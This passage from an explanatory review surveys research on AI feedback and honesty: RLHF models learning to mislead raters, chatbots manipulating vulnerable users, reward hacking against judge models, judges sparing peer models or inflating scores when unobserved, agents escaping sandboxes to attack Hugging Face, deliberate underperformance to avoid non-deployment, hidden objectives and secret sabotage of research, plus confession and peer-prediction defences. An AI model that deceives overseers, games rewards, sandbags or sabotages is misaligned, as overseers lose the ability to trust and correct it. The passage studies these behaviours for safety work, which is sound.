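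The experiments provide the least evidence about labelers who care what the finished model does. People gave up less than a cent on average to make an AI fairer, which doesn't show whether they would risk a day's pay. A developer could test whether labelers answer differently when they know their labels will train a model. It would randomly assign them to two real projects with the same questions and pay, one that trains a model and one that only measures an existing model.

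## Experiments in which models give or shape feedback

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who knowingly misreported their measurements, a labeler who checks a chatbot's answer can report honestly and still be wrong, because training on labelers' approval changes the answers they have to check. The chatbot has a stake in the sense defined in the first section, since its training rewards it for the labeler's approval. A strategyproof rule does not help here, because the labels are already honest.

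### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect with human raters. They used tasks with known answers: two-choice questions about long passages, and programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They fine-tuned two models of about seven billion parameters on these tasks, then trained them further with RLHF.

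For the questions, the reward came from a model fitted to people's judgements. One version used judgements of similar arguments, and another used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, Wen and colleagues observed that people check code by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

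The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
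|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. In the first row, raters' error rate after RLHF was worse than chance. It also rose by more than their approval rate did, so they must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

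Raters used the full three minutes per question both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. But after RLHF, the question-answering model's invented evidence was more plausible, and its answers consistently supported one choice, whereas earlier answers sometimes contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one case, the later program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier program. In the terms of strategic classification, passing the raters' tests took less effort than solving the problem.

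When Wen and colleagues used the true answers as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. A method that inspects a model's internals did little better than chance at detecting the effect, though it almost perfectly identifies flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The study's main limitation is that raters worked under time pressure, and with an hour per program they would presumably catch more errors.

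### Training that singles out some users

People who use a chatbot reveal more about themselves to it than paid raters do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, bookings, politics and advice about risky choices.

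The researchers set up the simulation so that some harmful answers earned good ratings. For example, users who wanted to return to a drug liked encouragement, and users who couldn't see that a booking had failed liked to hear that it had succeeded. At first almost all of the model's answers were harmless, but within a few rounds of training it was giving the harmful ones.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some users reward harmful encouragement and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent. When these users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while still giving the other 98% sound advice. Other differences in background produced the same result, so it did not depend on describing the users as gullible.

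The formula for the ideal policy in the first section helps to explain why such a small share is enough. It sets the probability of each answer separately for each prompt, regardless of how often the prompt occurs. If a conversation shows that the user will reward a harmful answer, the ideal policy favours that answer however rare such users are, and their number affects only how quickly training reaches this behaviour.

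Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, even up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible.

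The study had no real users, so it shows the effect of training on such ratings, but not how often people give them. The 2% result makes this limitation less serious, because a small minority is enough to create the danger. (A later section covers OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which involved real users' ratings.) A model usually has no information about the paid labeler who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labelers share, such as the habit of writing simple tests.

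### Training against a judge model

Models trained on a judge model's scores can learn to exploit its weaknesses. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue conversations, with a reward set by a judge with three billion parameters. The models produced implausibly long replies, repeated earlier turns word for word and offered several alternative replies in brackets. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. All the tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge. The researchers did not train against that judge, though, and doing so might have turned up different tricks.

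*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more controlled experiments, using judges with known biases. In one setting the judge favoured certain words, and in another it favoured answers that praise themselves. In both, from some point in training, the biased judge's score kept rising while the score without the bias stalled or fell. This did not happen in two other settings. Models that exploited the judge got worse at the tasks they had trained for, but some scored almost as well as before on general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks could miss the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that exploits learned against one flawed evaluator can carry over to new tasks.

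The judges can also exploit the feedback they are trained on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that earned reward for covering the points in human critiques. It learned to produce far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. A revised reward worked at first, but after longer training the judge began repeating identical critiques.

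Agents that can act outside the conversation have more ways to raise a score. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, report that in July 2026 agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation got out of their isolated environments. The agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face to raise their score on the evaluation, and compromised parts of its systems.

Formenti and colleagues propose using the same kind of optimisation to find a reward model's errors before a chatbot does. They train one language model to write answers and another to write rival answers that make a group of reward models disagree. People can then label the comparisons that cause the most disagreement. In small experiments with a synthetic source of true preferences, the method produced more comparisons that the reward models got clearly wrong. But it cannot flag errors that all the reward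 models share.

### Judges that score their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers from other models. A judge that usually picks its own answers may not have this bias, because a strong model often gives the better answer.

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions with known solutions. Its answer is better on 80 of them, and it votes for itself on 76 of those. On the 20 where its answer is worse, it votes for itself ten times. It therefore votes for itself on 86 questions and deserves to win 80. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the difference as

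$$\text{bias}=(1-a)\,u-a\,(1-d).$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, $d$ is how often it votes for itself on those, and $u$ is how often it votes for itself on the others. In the example, the bias is $0.2\times0.5-0.8\times0.05=0.06$. The first term is the share of questions on which the judge votes for itself although its answer is worse, and the second subtracts the share on which its answer is better but it does not vote for itself. Studies of self-preference therefore concentrate on $u$, which holds correctness fixed because it covers only questions where the judge's answer is worse.

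Even these votes may not depend on who wrote the answer. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and so vote almost at random. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask the judge to vote again. If the judge in the example votes for the substitute on nine of the 20 questions, only one of its ten undeserved votes can be due to self-preference.

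In reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half the effects that earlier studies would have reported were no longer statistically significant.

The remaining self-preference varied between models. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 13 percentage points less often than for others'. Larger models generally showed more self-preference, and asking judges to reason before voting did not reliably reduce it. The control is weaker on subjective tasks, such as judging helpfulness, where other language models had to decide which answer was better.

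*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no text, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection, but a simple classifier could identify the model from its selection about half the time.

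Without labels, the judge Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but almost every other judge also placed Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

They next told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores when told the selection was their own. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution, though it may be less effective for ordinary text, where a judge could recognise its own style.

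Stopping models from scoring their own answers is not enough to prevent bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that adjust for quality and still find that model judges favour models from their own family, such as earlier or smaller versions from the same developer.

### Judges that know what depends on the score

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether telling a judge what will happen to the model it is judging changes its verdict. Three judges classified 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. Before some verdicts, the researchers told the judge that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently removed, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

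On two safety benchmarks, each of these messages made every judge more lenient on average, by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest shift was on subtly harmful answers. One judge called 33.1% of these unsafe without any message and 23.3% with the message about deployment. The same judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and a keyword search of 4,560 such passages found no mention of the consequences. An overseer who reads a judge's reasoning could therefore miss the messages' influence.

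These results do not show that the judges were protecting other models. A judge responding to the consequences of its scores should have become stricter when a high score would release a harmful model to millions of people, but all three became more lenient. On ordinary questions, where a refusal is a bad answer, all three marked refusals as unsafe more often after being told that low scores meant removal. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of high stakes makes judges avoid conflict. They tested only three open-weight models, none among the strongest.

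Other experiments test something closer to a judge with an interest in the outcome. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in settings where their work could affect whether another model was shut down. All of them sometimes acted to protect the other model, for example by deliberately introducing errors into their work. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports that this behaviour can take the form of inflated scores and often occurs without any explicit incentive. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded their peers accurately when they appeared to be observed and altered the scores when they did not. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting the peer. The models learned about their relationship with it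 from documents in the test environment.

No reward depended on the other model's survival in these tests, so defining a stake by training reward does not directly predict the behaviour. Earlier training may have favoured something similar, or the documents may have prompted the models to act out a familiar kind of story. Either way, an overseer faces the same practical problem. A judge should not know whose work it is scoring or what depends on the score, but this is hard to arrange when the judge is an agent that can read a company's files.

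### Scoring answers by what they predict

If judges are unreliable, a developer can try to do without their verdicts. Qiu and colleagues do this with peer prediction. In each round, one model is the *source*, whose answer the method is scoring, and another is the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target was to give its actual answer, both with and without seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

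$$\log\Pr(\text{target}\mid\text{source})-\log\Pr(\text{target}).$$

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 25% without help, an honest source that raises this to 60% earns 0.88, and a misleading source that lowers it to 10% loses 0.92. The expert does not have to decide who is right. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average as a source.

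When all the models share the same prior beliefs, an honest source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Changing an answer by a fixed rule cannot add information. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium has a higher average score. Another equilibrium can have the same score, however. As with the Bayesian truth serum, scores would not fall if all the models swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert expected the swap.

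Their second theorem, covered in the section on scores and payments, allows for different prior beliefs but requires a large pool. A lie that fits one expert's beliefs seldom benefits the liar when the score depends on the average prediction of many experts with independently drawn beliefs.

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then put questions from a set of 37,079 to four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive. An expert with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. The researchers used these scores to build 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the high-scoring one. This restored most of the model's lost accuracy. Using a judge's scores instead worked less well, even when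 the judge had seven billion parameters.

They also tested whether the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Expert models with 0.135 to 7 billion parameters scored participant models with 2, 8 or 27 billion. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

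Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone and gains little from a witness. A weak juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of harm. The set-up may also contribute, because before each prediction the expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers. A capable expert might notice that the source lies and use its lies as clues.

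### Testing the peer prediction result

Most of the deception in these experiments came from models instructed to give false but convincing answers. A model that learned to deceive during training might do it more subtly, so Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which had learned through RLHF to mislead raters. Small experts again did better than large ones. However, that model has only seven billion parameters, and all the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier.

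The advantage of a small expert is also less consistent than the main result suggests. Another test measured how often an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive one. The rate ranged from 44% to 81% across pairs of expert and participant, and it was highest when a seven-billion-parameter expert scored participants about a fifth of its size, the opposite of the expected pattern.

Detecting deception differs from detecting errors. For individual answers, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 at best, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. For scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge, the correlation was 0.24. A developer looking for honest mistakes may therefore do better with a large judge than with peer prediction, at least for models in the tested range of 0.5 to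 8 billion parameters.

The theorems also don't guarantee that training will make models honest. They show that one model cannot gain much by lying if all the others are honest. A developer who trains several copies of one model changes all of them at once, and the theorems don't rule out a change that raises every copy's score. In the section on scores and payments, for example, two raters scored higher than honest raters by calling every long answer "flawed".

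The training experiment did not test this danger, because the researchers fixed the pairs of answers before training began and the model could not search for new answers that would raise its score. Wen and colleagues let their models search for such answers, and the models learned to exploit the raters' habits. The experiment with the damaged model also shows only that peer prediction can restore honesty that a model once had. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model.

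When several participants lie, the outcome depends on the expert. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half the pool of four. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when the pool was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The method also worked with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, so it doesn't simply reward similarity to the majority. But these deceptive models did not coordinate their lies, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem.

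Models can also agree on a falsehood without colluding. Peer prediction rewards shared mistakes, and models trained on much of the same text are likely to make them. This may be why, when Qiu and colleagues compared averages across subjects, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but not in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56. The second theorem rules out this problem by assuming that beliefs are drawn independently, but adding more models trained on the same text doesn't make that assumption true.

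Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for learners that follow the consensus of their evaluators. If most evaluators share a bias that favours the wrong action, the learner settles on that action, and more feedback doesn't help. Their remedy is to check evaluators occasionally against facts that the learner can verify, and to reduce the weight of those who fail. If biased evaluators do worse on these checks by an average margin of $\gamma$, their total weight after $t$ checks is at most

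$$\frac{\text{number of biased evaluators}}{\text{number of truthful evaluators}}\;e^{-\eta\gamma t},$$

where $\eta$ sets how severely the learner punishes errors. With 80% of evaluators biased and $\eta\gamma=0.1$, their weight falls below 1% after 60 checks. The method works only if the checks touch on the subject of the bias, so it needs some of the ground truth that peer prediction is designed to do without.

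## Experiments in training models to report their own misconduct

Peer prediction needs at least two parties with information about the same question. When the question is whether a model cheated on a task, the model may be the only party that has this information, and ordinary training can reward it for answering no.

Suppose a model writes a program that passes the available tests without doing what the user wanted, then describes its work. A single reward covers both the program and the description, and it is 1 if the grader believes the program is sound and 0 otherwise. A report that admits the cheat earns 0. If the grader spots one hidden cheat in five, a report that hides the cheat earns 0.8 on average, so training favours concealment. The developer could penalise hidden cheats more than admitted ones, but at this detection rate the penalty would have to be more than five times as large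 for training to favour admission, and the multiple grows as cheats become harder to find.

### A separate reward for the report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method by Joglekar, Chen and colleagues that gives the report its own reward. It has five steps:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities.
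2. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer, asks the model for a confession.
3. The model lists every instruction, stated or implied, that its answer should have followed, and explains whether the answer complied with each. It also lists ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. Training applies this score to the confession alone, and the answer keeps the reward it has already earned.

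In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't get the counts right, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that didn't count. In its confession, the model then marked the word-count instruction as not met. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to a tip line where offenders can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep what they gained from the offence.

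The method works only if the developer resists using confessions to lower the reward for answers. If admitting to cheating lowers the model's reward, the model again has an incentive to conceal it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) studied a related practice, training a model against the verdicts of a lie detector. The model became either more honest or better at evading the detector. It became more honest when the detector caught most lies, training used answers collected in advance, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

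### What GPT-5 Thinking admitted

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, which differed from its training tasks. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all answers, so it depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives these two rates separately for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states things it has made up.

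| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The published figures add up to only 95%. Based on these figures, the model admitted 93% of its hallucinations, but more than a fifth of its admissions were false. An overseer who rechecked every answer the model admitted hallucinating would catch most of the errors but waste some effort on correct answers.

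The full set of 12 tests also covered following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safety rules, and the impossible task of writing a program that takes almost no time to run. The model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the tests and to less than half in the other, which the average of 4.4% does not show.

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. This is encouraging, but the tests can show only a limited amount about honesty, because they tempted the model to misbehave in its answer without giving it much reason to lie about that afterwards. The researchers also found no deliberate omissions before confession training, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove.

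Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made its confessions more likely to state outright that it had failed to follow an instruction, and less likely to express uncertainty. More thorough checking by the model of its own work would produce the same change, so the result, though useful to an overseer, isn't evidence that a model would report misconduct it had reason to conceal.

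In one test, confession training instead made the model less likely to confess fully. The researchers had told the model that they would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. When its confession was incomplete, the model mostly admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid the threshold. Commenters on the post by Barak and colleagues found this worrying, because training had made the motive harder to detect in one of the few tests where researchers already had good evidence of it. The researchers replied that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it. To find the cause, an overseer can rerun the prompt without the threat and see whether the answers improve.

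### When the truth is the easiest report

The grader in OpenAI's method cannot reliably tell whether the answer complied. If it could, the developer could penalise violations directly and would have less need for a confession. The method therefore assumes that an honest account is easier to get past an imperfect grader than a false one.

Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training favours the cheat. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its grader, training favours an honest confession as long as the grader accepts honest ones more than half the time. This is plausible because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and checking one line is much easier than searching a whole program for faults.

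OpenAI tested the assumption with the word-count tasks, using the same weak judge model for both rewards. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to fool it with false labels. As training continued, the judge caught fewer failures in the answers, but the share of failures that the model confessed rose to nearly 100%. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with the task reward alone, so they can't say how much of the rise came from the confession reward. Word counts also suit the method unusually well, because even a weak judge can count the words in one sentence when the confession identifies it.

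The assumption fails if the model hasn't detected its own error. A model that has mistaken its invented reference for a real one will report that it followed the instruction to be accurate, so its confession will be honest but wrong. Rewarding honesty can't correct this, although it may lead the model to recheck its answer.

This training can also fail when the model can identify misconduct that the grader would probably miss. One commenter considered a subtle piece of tampering that the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing by itself. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the grader will misinterpret the explanation and mark the confession as inaccurate. The model then gets a higher reward on average by confessing a trivial fault and omitting the tampering. To make confessing the tampering the better option, the penalty for a detected omission would have to be more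 than 50 times the penalty for a misinterpreted confession. Barak and colleagues replied that they are adding a heavy penalty for omissions and exploring ways to give the grader more computing time than the model.

Another commenter raised an older problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. A model could report what a human reviewer would conclude from the visible evidence instead of what it knows. This strategy earns the same reward as honesty when the reviewer is right and more when the reviewer is wrong. The reviewer's mistakes therefore consistently favor this strategy over honesty, so further training will not average them out.

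Barak and colleagues replied that the strategy requires the model to predict what the grader will miss. A wrong guess lowers the reward, while the grader will almost always accept an admission backed by evidence. This argument is stronger for today's models than for future ones that may predict the grader better. A third commenter suggested planting opportunities to cheat in training tasks, so that the grader has an advance description of what an honest confession should contain. This would provide some ground truth, but honest confession would still have to generalise to cheats that nobody planted, and a capable model might recognise the planted ones.

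Barak and colleagues note that even an honest confession may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, which can show up in a model's written reasoning. When they gave an automated monitor the confession instead of the reasoning, the monitor often did worse. However, those tests mostly measured whether a hint had influenced the model's answer, which a confession isn't designed to report.

### From factual mistakes to hidden objectives

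In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) teach a model to admit factual mistakes on questions with known answers, then test whether it also admits things that an overseer could not have checked. They call the method *self-report fine-tuning*.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 conversations built from 385 school-level questions. Each question appears in two conversations, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The training included the first answers, so the model learned to answer wrongly half the time and to admit it when asked.

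They then gave the model tasks with 20 to 150 turns. In each task, the system prompt contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it strictly confidential. For example, a travel assistant had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and a day-trip planner had to keep sending the user's location to an outside email address. In two other tasks, a tutor had to obtain the user's email address or send the user a suspicious link. Control runs had no hidden objective.

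After each task, the researchers asked the model to choose between two statements, one saying that it had hidden goals beyond helping the user and the other saying that it had none. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of admissions that were true, with recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

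The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so its recall and F1 score were both 0. After training, the average F1 score was 0.98. A model would score about 0.98 if it admitted 97% of its hidden objectives and 99% of its admissions were true.

Li and colleagues also tried to recover the objectives themselves. They split each objective into three details and questioned the model ten times about each run. A detail counted as recovered if it appeared in at least half of the interviews. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. In a harder version, the system prompt also supplied an innocent cover story for the model to offer if it accidentally revealed something. This made little difference in three of the four tasks.

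The F1 score measures whether the model admits that it received an objective, not whether it acted on that objective. Models achieved their hidden objectives in 45% to 100% of runs, and the training did not significantly change that rate. An overseer who gets an admission therefore learns which objective the model was given, but still has to find out what the model did.

Further experiments suggest why such simple training had such a broad effect. When Li and colleagues trained the model on the admissions without teaching it to give the wrong answers, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives. GPT-4.1 was already honest about such mistakes, so it had little to learn from the admissions. Training it only to give wrong answers reduced the accuracy of its reports about those answers from 99% to 72%. The full method therefore makes the model somewhat dishonest and then trains it to stop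 being so.

Li and colleagues collected hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to correctly call those answers false had little effect on its honesty about hidden objectives, but training it to call them true restored much of the effect. The model seems to carry over the habit of reporting what it believes, even when the belief is mistaken.

### When training on reports changes behaviour

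A model that learns to give wrong answers may keep giving them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested this in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on-policy*, using factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. A model trained with the original recipe got 43% of them wrong. Li and colleagues had found no significant drop in performance on three difficult benchmarks when they prompted the model to reason step by step, so the damage seems to be greatest on short factual questions like those in the training data.

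Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by training GPT-4.1 on its own mistakes. (The "off-policy" mistakes in their title are ones the model would not have made.) The resulting model had an error rate of 11%, compared with 48% for the model they trained on supplied mistakes, but it was much less likely to reveal hidden objectives. In another test, they instructed models to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on supplied mistakes confessed 48 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the gap was 5 points.

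Chaurasia and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, which is that a model believes its own mistakes, so calling them false doesn't teach it to report its beliefs. They compared training on mistakes that the model made only occasionally with training on mistakes that it made most of the time. The results were almost the same, so the cause remains unclear. All these experiments used GPT-4.1, and most used a single training run.

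After self-report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 also became less obedient to the system prompt. When a user's instruction conflicted with it, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. The order to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt, so a model that ignores such orders more often would reveal more secrets without being any more honest. Li and colleagues think the weaker obedience probably contributes to the main result but is unlikely to be its main cause, and they call for tests in which a model can report honestly without disobeying.

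A developer can avoid both side effects by training a copy of the model and using it only for questioning. Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks, then gave the records to the trained copy and questioned it as though it had done the work. The copy still admitted most hidden objectives, but it revealed fewer details and the cover story became more effective.

OpenAI's method doesn't train the model to misbehave in its answers. But the answer and the confession come from the same network, so training on one can change the other even though their rewards are separate. Confession training may also create a new weakness. One commenter, who had won prize money by getting over 20 models to leak secrets into a part of the output that the user supposedly couldn't see, asked whether training models to confess would make this trick more effective. Barak and colleagues agreed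 that a deployed model would have to learn to ignore confession requests that didn't come from the developer.

### Which kinds of honesty training carry over

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared methods for making a varied set of dishonest models honest. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers across five settings from 27% to 65%. In three of the settings, the models had been trained to lie, and the examples were unrelated to those lies. Training only on reports of earlier deception raised the share to 52%.

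The Anthropic researchers also tried something close to OpenAI's separate report. They marked off a section of the output for honest statements only and trained the model to tell the truth there. This worked no better than training the model to be honest in general and adding the marked section afterwards. When they trained the model to lie about something in its ordinary answers, it tended to lie about the same thing in the marked section. OpenAI's method uses reinforcement learning on a stronger model, so this result doesn't refute it. But it does mean that a habit of lying could still carry over into the report, even though separating the rewards removes the incentive to lie there.

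Together, the comparison and the work of Li and colleagues support the conclusion that training can correct dishonesty, and that the correction can carry over to unrelated subjects, provided that the training includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. To show that confession training has this effect, researchers would need a test in which a model without that training lies in its confessions.

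Training a model to recognise its lies has been less successful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples of true and false statements by models in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" They measured the chance that a model rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement, where guessing would score 0.5. Training raised this score from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie in the training data, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 for other kinds. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 or more without this training.

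Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then chose a wrong option that had a star and justified the choice without mentioning the star. It may have concealed the reason, or the part of the network that writes explanations may have had no information about it, in which case honesty training cannot help. Models also judged a conversation more accurately when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied, so an outside judge may sometimes be more reliable.

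### Misconduct that nobody instructed

In Li and colleagues' tests, the model could read its hidden objective in the system prompt throughout the interview. A model that acquires a bad habit in training has no text like this to read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to such a model, since it might pursue an objective without being able to describe it.

Researchers can imitate this case by fine-tuning a model to misbehave, but then they have to establish that it knows what it is doing. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that many problems with testing lie detectors also affect the simple method of asking a model whether it just lied. For example, a model that learns to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. *Did you lie?* (2026) examined seven families of models trained to deceive and, for most of them, found little evidence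 that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Its own 13 test models give better evidence, because they describe the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and then deny it when asked. One of them, for example, avoids giving meat recipes out of concern for animals.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train models to describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning. They fine-tune many copies of one base model to have different known habits, then train a single small add-on that makes each copy describe its own habit. Anthropic reports that the add-on also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways. This partly answers the objection to tests with written instructions, although the add-on learns from habits that researchers chose and implanted.

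Some language models from Chinese developers provide a more natural test because their ordinary training taught them to censor political subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they knew at least some of the facts. Fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to get the truth, but no method eliminated false answers entirely. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. However, the developers presumably wanted the censorship, so these models may differ from one that learned to hide its cheating because graders rewarded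 the result.

Some evidence concerns misconduct that models began on their own. A summary published by MATS, an AI safety research programme, describes agents that learned to report themselves when instructed to misbehave, and that also did so when they pursued harmful goals without instructions. Separately, Anthropic found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged AI research it objected to. It replaced values that the experiment depended on with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked directly, so an overseer who asked only after visible failures would not have found out.

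## User ratings, paid labels and self-declared data in running systems

Researchers who test confessions usually know what the model did, because they planted the misconduct or can rerun the task. In a running system, the people who rate, label or declare something have real stakes and may number in the millions, but investigators seldom have honest reports to compare with theirs. Investigators therefore look for patterns that honest reporting would be unlikely to produce.

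One such trace is *bunching*, an excess of values just on the favourable side of a cutoff, like the exam scores that New York teachers raised to the pass mark. Another is a set of reports too alike to be independent. Investigators can also compare the reports with a second source whose respondents had nothing to gain. Bunching shows that somebody moved values across the cutoff and roughly how many, but not which ones, because a family that is truly just below the cutoff looks the same as one that somebody put there. If everybody inflates their reports by a similar amount and there is no cutoff, the whole distribution shifts and no break appears.

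### Store requests at Zara

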